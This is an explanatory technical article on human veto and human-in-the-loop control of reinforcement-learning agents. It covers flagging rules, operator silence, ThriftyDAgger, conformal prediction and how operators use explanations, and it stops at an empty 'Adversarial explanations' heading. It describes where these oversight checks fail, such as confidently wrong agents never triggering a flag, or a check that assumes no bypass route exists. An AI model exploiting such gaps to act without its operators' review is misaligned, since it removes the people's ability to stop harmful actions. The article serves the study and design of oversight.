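# Human veto over the actions of reinforcement-learning agents

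## What a human veto is and where it sits in the control loop

In reinforcement learning, a human veto is a person's decision to stop a trained software agent's chosen action before it takes effect. The agent may drive a robot, switch lines in a power grid or run commands on a computer. When it proposes an action, a person called the operator can reject it, and the system then does something else. Engineers add a veto because an agent that does well on average can still occasionally pick an action that injures someone or breaks something expensive. How much the veto helps depends on which actions reach the operator, how long the operator has to answer, what happens when no answer comes, and what the agent learns from the rejection.

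### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts that rule to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

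For example, a warehouse robot at a crossing of two aisles can go straight over, wait one step, or take a detour. Its designer sets a reward of 10 for reaching the packing station, −100 for a collision, and 0 for any other step, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot goes straight over, it reaches the station on the third step, for a discounted reward of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Waiting first reduces this to 7.3, and the detour, which takes six steps, reduces it to 5.9.

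These figures are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action in a state and then following the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s, a, \pi\right]$$

If a forklift is behind the nearest rack and going straight over has a 5% chance of ending in a collision, the true Q-value of going falls to $0.05 \times (-100) + 0.95 \times 8.1 \approx 2.7$, well below that of waiting. Going is better only if the chance of a collision is under about 0.75%. But a robot that trained in aisles without forklifts will still estimate the value of going at 8.1, so it will propose going, which would be the right choice if the estimate were correct. An operator who can see the forklift has good reason to veto the move.

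An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value never finds out whether another would have been better, so during training it also tries actions that look worse. This is exploration. In Q-learning, a classic method, each trial moves the old estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

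*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates Watkins and Dayan's 1992 result that these estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Taken literally, this condition requires the agent to drive into the forklift again and again. A veto is meant to prevent those collisions, so whoever adds one has to decide what the agent should learn about actions it never completes.

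Q-learning is an off-policy method. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as estimating the values of the best policy regardless of which policy chooses the actions, whereas an on-policy method estimates the values of the policy in use. In a standard textbook example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling off, and it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the short path along the cliff edge and sometimes falls off during training, while Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns a longer path away from the edge. The distinction matters more with a veto in place, because some of the actions come from the operator rather than the agent's policy.

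### The loop in five steps

A system with a veto runs through the same cycle at every time step $t$.

1. The agent proposes. In state $s_t$ its policy selects the proposed action, $\hat{a}_t$.
2. A rule flags the proposal or passes it. A flag sends $\hat{a}_t$ to the operator; a pass sends it straight to execution. Some designs flag everything.
3. The operator answers, by approving or rejecting the action or supplying another, or fails to answer in time.
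4. The system executes an action, $a_t$. This equals $\hat{a}_t$ if the proposal passed or survived the operator's check. Otherwise it is a fallback action, $b_t$.
5. The system records the state, the proposed action, the operator's answer, the executed action and the result.

At the crossing, the robot proposes "go" as $\hat{a}_t$. A rule about blind corners flags the action, the operator sees the forklift and rejects it, and the robot executes the fallback, "wait". The robot then receives a reward of zero for waiting. An ordinary reinforcement-learning record stores only one action, so if "go" is mistakenly recorded with that reward, the robot could learn that crossing in front of forklifts carries no penalty. Theorists have since built a formal model of agents whose actions are modified in this way.

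*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework for robots around the same gap between proposal and execution. The agent only proposes actions. A separate software layer checks each proposal and returns one of four results: allow, modify, deny or escalate to a person. A "modify" result can slow a robot arm or lower its grip force without consulting anyone. A difference between $\hat{a}_t$ and $a_t$ therefore does not prove that a person intervened, so the log must also record the reason for the change.

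The check must also sit on the only path from agent to motors. Qin and colleagues prove that no request bypasses their check, but they assume that the machinery accepts commands from no other source, which is most of what they set out to prove. An audit of 240,000 logged decisions in simulation found no bypasses. The check can still misjudge actions, however. In one set of 1,000 trials, it blocked 490 unauthorised actions and let 17 through.

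### What happens when the operator is silent

People miss alerts, hesitate and leave the room, so every design must specify what happens when the person does not respond. Some designs differ only in this respect. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) compares two ways of supervising a weapon system that classifies what it detects as target or noise. With a human "in the loop" (the approval rule), an engagement proceeds only if the person actively authorises it. With a human "on the loop" (the objection rule), it proceeds unless the person actively aborts it. The person has the same information and options in both.

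Qin and colleagues distinguish five authority modes that cover a wider range of interventions. Their definitions specify when the operator may step in, but what happens if the operator says nothing has to be inferred from how each mode works. The table adds the objection rule to these five.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Confirms an action before execution | The action does not happen |
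| Approval-on-escalation | Confirms only high-risk actions | Escalated actions stay blocked; the others proceed |
| Objection rule | May reject an action within a set time before execution | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| Interrupt-enabled | May pause or stop the system at any time | The action runs to its end |
| Takeover-enabled | May assume direct control | The agent stays in control |
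| Review-only | Inspects actions after execution | None; the action has already happened |

Objection and interruption both let the action go ahead if the human stays silent. An objection comes before the action starts, while an interruption can leave a robot arm halfway through a lift, and someone or something then has to return it to a safe position. Even blocking an action in advance can do harm, for example when a robot waits for approval in a forklift's path.

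Takeover poses its own difficulty when control passes to the human. In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks was developing a remote manipulator system at MIT that let the operator take control by pulling the control stick. The operator's control arm and the robot arm were often in different positions at that point, so Brooks added a separate takeover state to remove the mismatch before manual control began.

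A single system can use several of these arrangements in one task. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot fetches an object from a shared workspace. The governance layer lets it navigate freely but limits the force and speed of its grasp. When a person walks close, the layer pauses the robot and switches to human supervision until the area is clear. In the team's simulations, the system intercepted 97% of unauthorised actions with all components in place and 79% without the human one, which gives some idea of how much the human part contributes. Because the whole evaluation ran in simulation, these figures reflect the value of having the human channel but provide little evidence of how well a tired operator would use it.

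### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a person could approve or veto a computer's actions is older than most reinforcement learning research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. It is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the person, who can review the action afterwards.

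*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls this ladder "mind-limiting" because a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. The paper proposes separate scales for automation and human control, with the goal of building systems that score high on both. With a veto, the robot at the crossing can choose all its own actions and still be unable to execute a dangerous one without the operator's consent. But how much control the operator really has depends on how well they can judge the proposed actions, which neither scale measures.

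*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) linked the human veto to learning agents through a general scheme. All traffic between the agent and its environment passes through a program, which can change the states and rewards the agent receives or the actions that reach the environment. The program works without information about how the agent learns. A veto is the special case in which a person receives a proposed action and returns either the same action or a different one. Action pruning, which removes bad actions from the agent's choices, is another.

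One example is a grid with pits of lava. If the agent tries to step into one, the program sends nothing to the environment and returns the agent's current state with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no signal that a person intervened, so for the learning algorithm a veto is indistinguishable from hitting a wall and receiving a large penalty.

Abel and colleagues also show how much error a blocker can tolerate. If each entry in its table of Q-values is off by at most $\beta$, it should block an action only when that action's estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state. This rule never blocks the best action, because errors of $\beta$ in opposite directions can put its estimate at most $2\beta$ below the highest. Any other permitted action is truly at most $4\beta$ worse than the best, with $2\beta$ coming from the permitted gap and $\beta$ from the error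 in each of the two estimates. At the crossing, with estimates of 7.3 for waiting, 5.9 for the detour and 2.7 for going, and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 5.3, so the blocker rules out going but permits the detour. The $4\beta$ bound applies only to a single action, and an agent that makes the worst permitted choice at every step can lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is ten times the single-action bound when $\gamma = 0.9$.

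The experiments were small, and they used programs in place of a person to block actions, because the team expected real supervision to slow training too much. In a version of the game Catcher with a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast, an agent that was blocked from speeding did much better early on than one that had to learn the limit itself. The unblocked agent had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse. In a taxi game, blocking the agent from dropping passengers at the wrong place sped up learning for both algorithms tested. The results therefore show how much a veto helps when the blocker never errs. A real person did the blocking in an experiment with Atari games the same year.

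### Training, deployment and other kinds of human input

Abel and colleagues' vetoes happen during training, when the agent is exploring and many of its proposals are bad. Each veto prevents some damage and also changes what the agent learns. After deployment, vetoes may no longer affect learning. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers must decide whether a deployed agent keeps learning, runs on a fixed policy or goes back for retraining when its surroundings change. An agent with a fixed policy will make the same proposal in the same situation even after an operator has vetoed it. If the agent keeps learning, every veto is also a training signal, whether or not the operator intends it.

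Retzlaff and colleagues list several other ways for people to guide a learning agent. An adviser recommends an action, which the agent may be free to ignore. A demonstrator performs the task for the agent to imitate. Raters compare actions or outcomes, as in the training of ChatGPT, where a model trained on human feedback supplied the reward. These methods all work by changing what the agent does later, whereas a veto takes effect immediately and would stop the robot at the crossing even if the robot learned nothing from it.

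Vetoes, advice and demonstrations overlap in practice. An operator who rejects "go" and orders "wait" has given advice along with the veto, and one who takes the controls and drives around the forklift has given a demonstration. A bare "no" carries less information than either. At the crossing, it leaves the agent to choose between waiting and taking the detour, and for a car that can steer at any angle, it rules out only one angle.

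## Deciding which actions to send to the operator

An agent may choose several actions a second, and nobody can check them all for long, so most designs flag only some proposals. Each flag takes the operator's time and delays the task. The flagging rule therefore needs a score that the system can compute before the action happens and that is high when a check is worthwhile. There are six common candidates for this score.

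### Six signals and where each one fails

Many policies give a probability to every available action, and the spread of those probabilities is the cheapest signal to compute. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. Suppose the warehouse robot, which trained in aisles without forklifts, puts 98% on going straight over the crossing and 1% each on waiting and the detour. Its entropy is 0.11, against a maximum of 1.10 for three actions, so the rule lets the move through even if a forklift is coming. If the robot is split evenly between passing a pallet on the left and on the right, with both sides clear, its entropy is 0.69 and the rule flags the choice to the operator needlessly.

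A second signal is disagreement among an ensemble. Engineers train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the same data and measure how much the copies' proposed actions differ. The copies tend to differ more where the data did not make the right action clear, but they can also agree on a wrong action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. When the car in front turned sharply, the human supervisor saw a need to step in, but disagreement did not trigger a request for help. It did trigger one when a more practised agent was handling a curve correctly.

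Novelty is the distance between the current state and the states the agent has met before. If the state is a short list of sensor readings, the system can measure the distance to the nearest stored state directly. This is much harder with camera images, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses ensemble disagreement as a stand-in for novelty. A novelty test can flag harmless states, such as one where a rack has been repainted, and miss familiar states that leave little room for error, such as when the agent is moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Hoque and colleagues worry more about missing the second kind of state, which they call bottlenecks.

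To catch bottlenecks, they estimate the probability of failure. They train a Q-value with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which makes it a discounted probability of success, and define risk as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)$$

Discounting makes distant successes look risky. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a guaranteed success 50 steps away has a value of about 0.61, so its "risk" is 0.39 although nothing can go wrong. This measure also captures task failure rather than harm. A robot that clips a worker's foot but still delivers its parcel counts as a success unless the definition of the goal excludes hitting people.

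Criticality measures how much the choice of action matters. One simple version is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state. With the forklift at the crossing, the true values are 7.3 for waiting, 5.9 for the detour and 2.7 for going, a gap of 4.6. In an empty aisle where every route works equally well, the gap is near zero. Hoque and colleagues make a similar point about robot arms, noting that a gripper can depart from what a person would do without consequence while moving through free space, but not while closing on an object. However, the agent usually supplies the Q-values, and its estimates can be wrong. The robot that has never encountered a forklift estimates 8.1 for going, which shrinks the gap to 2.2 and ranks the dangerous action highest.

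Finally, the system can simulate the proposed action many times and count how often something goes wrong. This works best where the physics is well understood, as in voltage control on a power grid. The simulator has to include the hazard, and rare hazards need many runs to detect. If a hazard occurs in 2% of runs, 100 simulations will miss it entirely about 13% of the time.

The first three signals measure how unsure the agent is, or how unfamiliar its situation is. The other three estimate what could happen. An agent can be confidently wrong about a forklift and unsure about two harmless ways round a pallet, so a system that flags only on uncertainty will miss the first case and flag the second needlessly. Whether to interrupt the operator depends on the chance of harm and its size, and uncertainty helps only as far as it predicts them.

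### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is harmful and $L$ the cost of that harm. Executing the action unchecked then costs $pL$ on average. A check costs $c$ in the operator's time. The operator rejects a share $h$ of harmful actions, and each of those costs only $D$, the cost of the fallback action. The operator also wrongly rejects a share $f$ of acceptable actions, which then cost $D$ instead of nothing. The expected cost with a check is

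$$c + p\left[hD + (1-h)L\right] + (1-p)fD$$

Subtracting this from $pL$ gives the gain from review:

$$G = p\,h\,(L-D) - (1-p)\,f\,D - c$$

Review pays when $G$ is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{fD + c}{h(L-D) + fD}$$

With the invented values $L = 100$, $D = 5$, $h = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is $1.5/76.5$, or about 2%. If the operator catches only 30% of harmful actions ($h = 0.3$), the threshold rises to $1.5/29$, or about 5%. A less reliable operator should therefore see fewer actions, because each check prevents less harm on average.

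The system can also skip the operator and take the fallback immediately, at a cost of $D$. With $h = 0.8$, this option has the lowest cost when $p$ exceeds about 15%, so asking the operator is best only when $p$ is between 2% and 15%. With $h = 0.3$, asking the operator is never best, because executing the action costs least when $p$ is below 5% and automatic fallback costs least above that. Setting the flagging rule therefore requires measured human error rates.

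The formula covers a single step, so it leaves out how a rejection changes later steps. It also leaves out any harm done while the robot waits for an answer, and assumes that $h$ stays the same however many flags the operator receives. Above all, it assumes that $p$ is known. The robot that has never seen a forklift will estimate $p$ at close to zero and never reach the threshold. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend setting escalation thresholds by explicitly trading off missed detections, false alarms, delay and review workload, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't quantify the trade-off. In practice, many designers set the threshold without assigning a numerical value to harm.

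### ThriftyDAgger: a budget for questions

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, sets its threshold for requesting help by how often the operator is willing to be interrupted. It is one of a family of imitation-learning methods, in which a robot learns to copy a person, that collect corrections in the states where the robot struggles. The operator responds to a request by taking over instead of vetoing one action, but the robot still has to decide when to ask. An earlier method, EnsembleDAgger, asked for help in novel states. ThriftyDAgger added risk, so the robot hands over control if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

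The operator chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps. The algorithm sets the novelty threshold so that 1% of all the states the robot has visited exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Because either signal can trigger a request, the total can approach twice the budget. In the main simulation, novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

The rules for handing control back to the robot are stricter. The robot's risk must fall below the median of its past values, a much lower threshold than the one that triggered the request. Its proposed action must also be close to what the person is doing, which can be checked only while the person is in control. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth, just as a thermostat switches on and off at different temperatures. Hoque and colleagues measure the operator's burden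 as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of each intervention. If switching takes as long as ten actions, four interventions of five actions each create a burden of 60 units, while a single intervention of 20 actions creates a burden of 30.

The first test of the method used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 after training with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in, and in 24 after training only to copy demonstrations. Removing either novelty or risk cut the number of successes to 49, which is good evidence that the two signals catch different problems. The method required more actions from the person per training episode, about 44 against 20 for HG-DAgger, because the strict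 hand-back rule made interventions longer.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. With the three methods in which the robot asks for human input, they also played a card-matching game between requests.

| Method | What triggers an intervention | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game |
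| SafeDAgger | Predicted gap between robot's and person's actions | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | As SafeDAgger, with a stricter hand-back rule | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants completed more robot tasks with ThriftyDAgger than when they decided for themselves when to intervene, probably because watching three robots at once is hard. On a physical surgical robot, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger routed a cable around pegs without help in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger, but this difference is too small to mean much. The operator's job in these experiments was to finish tasks the robot was stuck on, and a failure meant a dropped ring. None of the experiments measured how well people spot a harmful proposal.

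A budget sets how many questions a robot asks, regardless of the stakes. With a 1% budget, a robot that has become nearly flawless will still flag the most unusual 1% of its states, and a robot doing dangerous work may need to ask far more often than the budget allows.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. Later methods are mostly attempts to replace those estimates.

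Cai and colleagues train a model to predict when an expert would intervene. They train it to score the expert's actions −1 and to score agent actions +1 if they differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. A second training term passes high scores back to the states that lead up to a mistake, so the agent can request help before making it. As the agent comes to match the expert, the scores fall and it requests help less often. With 2,000 steps of expert help for each method, agents trained this way completed 82% of drives on unfamiliar simulated roads, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. On a simple test road, the new method requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also requested it on clear stretches.

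The expert in those tests was a neural network, and no people took part. The training signal is also flawed because it treats any large difference from the expert as a reason to intervene. Hoque and colleagues had criticised this assumption, because a large difference can be harmless in open space and a small one can ruin a grasp.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) monitors progress on the task and ignores the policy altogether. A general-purpose video model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The system requests help if progress falls sharply over a short window, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stalls over a longer one. The same settings worked across eight simulated and physical tasks. On four real-robot tasks, final success rates were 80%, 40%, 45% and 90%, compared with 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% for ThriftyDAgger, though each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

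This signal comes too late for a veto because progress drops only after the object has slipped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeated failed grasps can go on for several seconds before the system reacts. The signal suits takeovers in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo. To let the robot ask before it acts, they suggest adding a predictive model of the world, which would mean simulating outcomes again.

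In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) apply learned intervention to a robot trained by reinforcement learning. A scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers it back towards a demonstrated path, and a program that follows a scripted plan. It learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus a penalty for using the controller or the program. Because effective help could mask how much the policy has improved, the system regularly runs the policy alone for a while. On one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

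Across five physical tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 90% of attempts, and people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of training steps. A comparison method that relied on a human operator for corrections reached 84%, with people in control for 54% of steps. The new system still got help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two automated controllers. This fits the calculation above: many interventions don't need a person when a decent automatic fallback exists. However, someone had to be ready to stop the robot, and the 0.77% doesn't include the time spent watching.

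### Conformal prediction: asking enough to reach a target

Another way to set the threshold is to start from the success rate the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that plan with a large language model. Its system, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. If the model is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it writes up to four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds one more, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

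Those probabilities may be badly off, so the team calibrates them on $N$ example scenarios with known correct answers. For each one, it computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To succeed in a share $1-\epsilon$ of cases, it takes as its cutoff $\hat{q}$ the score at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

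With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the cutoff is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and when several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The set of remaining options is guaranteed to contain the correct one in at least 85% of new scenarios. In its basic form, this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios. Ren and colleagues use a stricter cutoff so that it holds for a single calibration set with 99% confidence. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model leaves more options in the set, which leads to more requests for help. When the team swapped in GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of cases.

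Turning this into a guarantee about finished tasks requires further assumptions. New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so a warehouse that starts using forklifts needs new calibration examples. The person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the scene accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but hardware and control problems meant the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

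The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios and doesn't account for how bad each failure is. A 15% error allowance could cover 15 misplaced blocks or 15 metal bowls put in microwaves per 100 tasks. If the only option in the set is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. The guarantee limits how often these confident mistakes happen but doesn't rule them out.

Conformal prediction avoids some unnecessary questions. In a sorting task with a target of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability passed a set level, succeeded about as often but asked at 72% of steps. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials. *Introspective Planning* (2024) shows that KnowNo sometimes fails to ask when it should and sometimes asks unnecessarily. The paper's method has the model write an explanation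 before calibration to make its choices more precise. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to teams of robots, again assuming that users help faithfully and the robots execute their plans without error.

### What an agent can guarantee by asking in unfamiliar states

Conformal methods allow a fixed failure rate, which is hard to justify when a single failure can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents that must avoid such failures while they learn, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a low chance at any one step makes the whole score low.

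Their first result is negative. In general, an agent that asks less and less often over time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Escaping this result takes two assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. The other, called local generalization, is that advice given in one state remains nearly as safe in similar states. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $m(s)$ is the mentor's choice there, then for some constant $\lambda$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

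$$\left|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\right| \le \lambda \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The resulting rule is a form of novelty detection. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. This is more careful than checking only whether the current state is familiar, because the agent needs a precedent for the particular action.

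Under these assumptions, as the time horizon grows, the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It shows that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, in environments where some actions can't be undone and the agent is never reset. Both results are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor is only guaranteed to be about as safe as that mentor.

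The price is the number of questions. Over $T$ steps, with states described by $n$ numbers, the bound on requests grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, a million steps produce about 32,000 requests (3% of steps) when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 (more than half) when $n = 10$. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact description of its surroundings that still distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones. If the robot's sensors can't detect a forklift behind the rack, the crossing looks the same with and without one, so the distance between the two states is zero and the robot doesn't ask.

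### When handing over costs something

Asking also takes attention, and transferring control between the agent and the operator carries its own risk. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, work out when the benefit of a takeover outweighs these drawbacks. Let $\Delta$ be the expected future benefit of having the operator in control instead of the agent. The operator incurs a penalty $k_H$ for taking over, and the agent incurs a penalty $k_A$ for requesting a handover. If the agent makes no request, an attempted override succeeds only with probability $q$, which represents how readily the operator steps in.

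An override without a request has an expected benefit of $q\Delta$ and costs $k_H$, so it beats leaving the agent in control when $\Delta \ge k_H/q$. An agreed handover is certain to happen but costs $k_H + k_A$, so the override is the cheaper of the two only while $\Delta \le k_A/(1-q)$. Both conditions can hold only if

$$q \ge \frac{k_H}{k_H + k_A}$$

With takeover costs of 0.3 for the person and 0.2 for the agent, the threshold is 0.6. If the operator steps in 70% of the time, an unprompted override makes sense when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If the operator steps in only 40% of the time, an unprompted override is never the best choice, and the system should either leave the agent in control or have it ask the operator. A design that relies on unprompted overrides therefore needs attentive operators, and flags matter most when the operator is distracted or inclined to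 trust the machine.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the policy on a simulated drone descending to a set height. The policy's total cost was 40.5, which was 6% lower than with the simulated human in control throughout and 11% lower than with the autopilot in control throughout. (The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which don't match its results table.) A simpler rule, which called in the human whenever the drone was too far from its target, had a total cost of 55.3, higher than with either the human or the autopilot alone. That rule didn't account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would respond. The human in these tests was a control program with a fixed schedule of attention, and the optimal policy was given that schedule in advance. With a real operator, the system would have to estimate $q$ from past interventions, and it would have little data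 if the operator rarely stepped in.

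## What the operator is shown and can answer

When a rule flags the robot's move at the crossing, a request appears on the operator's screen. A full request would include the action (go straight over), the reason for the flag (blind corner), the expected result (arrival in three steps), the robot's confidence, the alternatives and the time left to answer. These items come from different parts of the system, and several are unrelated to why the robot chose to go.

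### Where each item comes from

The proposed action comes directly from the policy, so the operator can trust that it is the action the agent would take, but the display has to translate it into a form the operator can understand. A policy for a robot arm, for example, may output joint torques, which nobody can judge by eye, so the display needs to draw the path the gripper would follow. It also needs to show more than one step, because "forward for a tenth of a second" looks harmless wherever the robot is heading.

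The reason given for a flag explains why the rule raised it, not why the policy chose the action, but it still helps the operator decide what to check. The operator can look for something unfamiliar in the scene if the flag was for novelty, or check whether the task is about to fail if it was for a high risk estimate.

Under the objection rule, the operator has until the action runs. Under the approval rule, the operator has until waiting becomes dangerous, which the system can estimate from positions and speeds. For example, a forklift 12 metres away and approaching at 3 metres per second arrives in four seconds.

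The confidence shown to the operator is usually the probability the policy assigns to the action or the gap between the two highest Q-values. If the robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the gap shows how far that action scored above the next best. Neither number is the probability that the action is safe. If the policy assigns 98% to "go" and the operator reads this as a 98% chance of success, the operator may approve a move that causes a collision.

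Predicted consequences are harder to produce. The system can run the action through a simulator and show a typical outcome and a bad one, but an agent that learned without a simulator never used such a forecast to choose. The system could instead show the outcome the agent was working towards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that no general method can recover this outcome after ordinary training, because a Q-value merges all possible futures into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could mean a reward of 10 on the third step or a reward of 9 on the second. They propose collecting the missing information during training, in a form that stays consistent with the Q-values. At the crossing, the system could then show a forecast of the robot reaching the station, and the operator would see that the forklift was missing from it.

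### Do explanations change the decision?

Many systems add an explanation of why the agent prefers its action. A feature-importance chart ranks the inputs that contributed most. A policy graph condenses the agent's recorded behaviour into a network of simplified states and the actions that link them. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses such graphs to answer questions about what an agent intends, how it plans to achieve it and why it is not doing something else. Because the graph is built from observed behaviour, it shows patterns in what the agent does and may not reflect the computation that produced them.

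The best evidence on how people use explanations comes from intensive care. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor makes the final decision, so this works like an approval rule in which the doctor has plenty of time to think.

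In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 clinicians four cases each. One case came with no advice, one with a sentence of advice, one with a feature-importance chart as well, and one with five ranked alternatives. The clinicians rated the advice more useful with the chart than without it. Yet their choices matched the system's about 42% of the time regardless of the display, compared with 33% for clinicians who had not seen the advice. The team had picked cases where the system disagreed with common practice, and each display covered only 24 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

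Another problem was that the chart ranked the measurements that had put the patient in a particular state but did not show why that state called for a particular dose. One clinician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen level would lead to fluids and not vasopressors, which the chart did not explain.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for simulated cases. Advice alone shifted the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, and advice with a feature-importance explanation shifted it by 85. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

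Both experiments measured influence, because nobody knows the correct dose. For a veto, it matters more whether explanations help people catch bad advice. The same team's *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) tested this with 19 physicians in a simulated ward. The recommendations were invented, and some were deliberately unsafe. Each came with four explanations, one of which compared Q-values. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but they spent nearly all the extra fixations on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm that difference.

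These doctors had minutes per case, and an operator with four seconds will get even less from a chart. The results support giving screen space first to things the operator can check against the world, such as the planned path, and then to reasons for the agent's preference.

### Adversarial explanations

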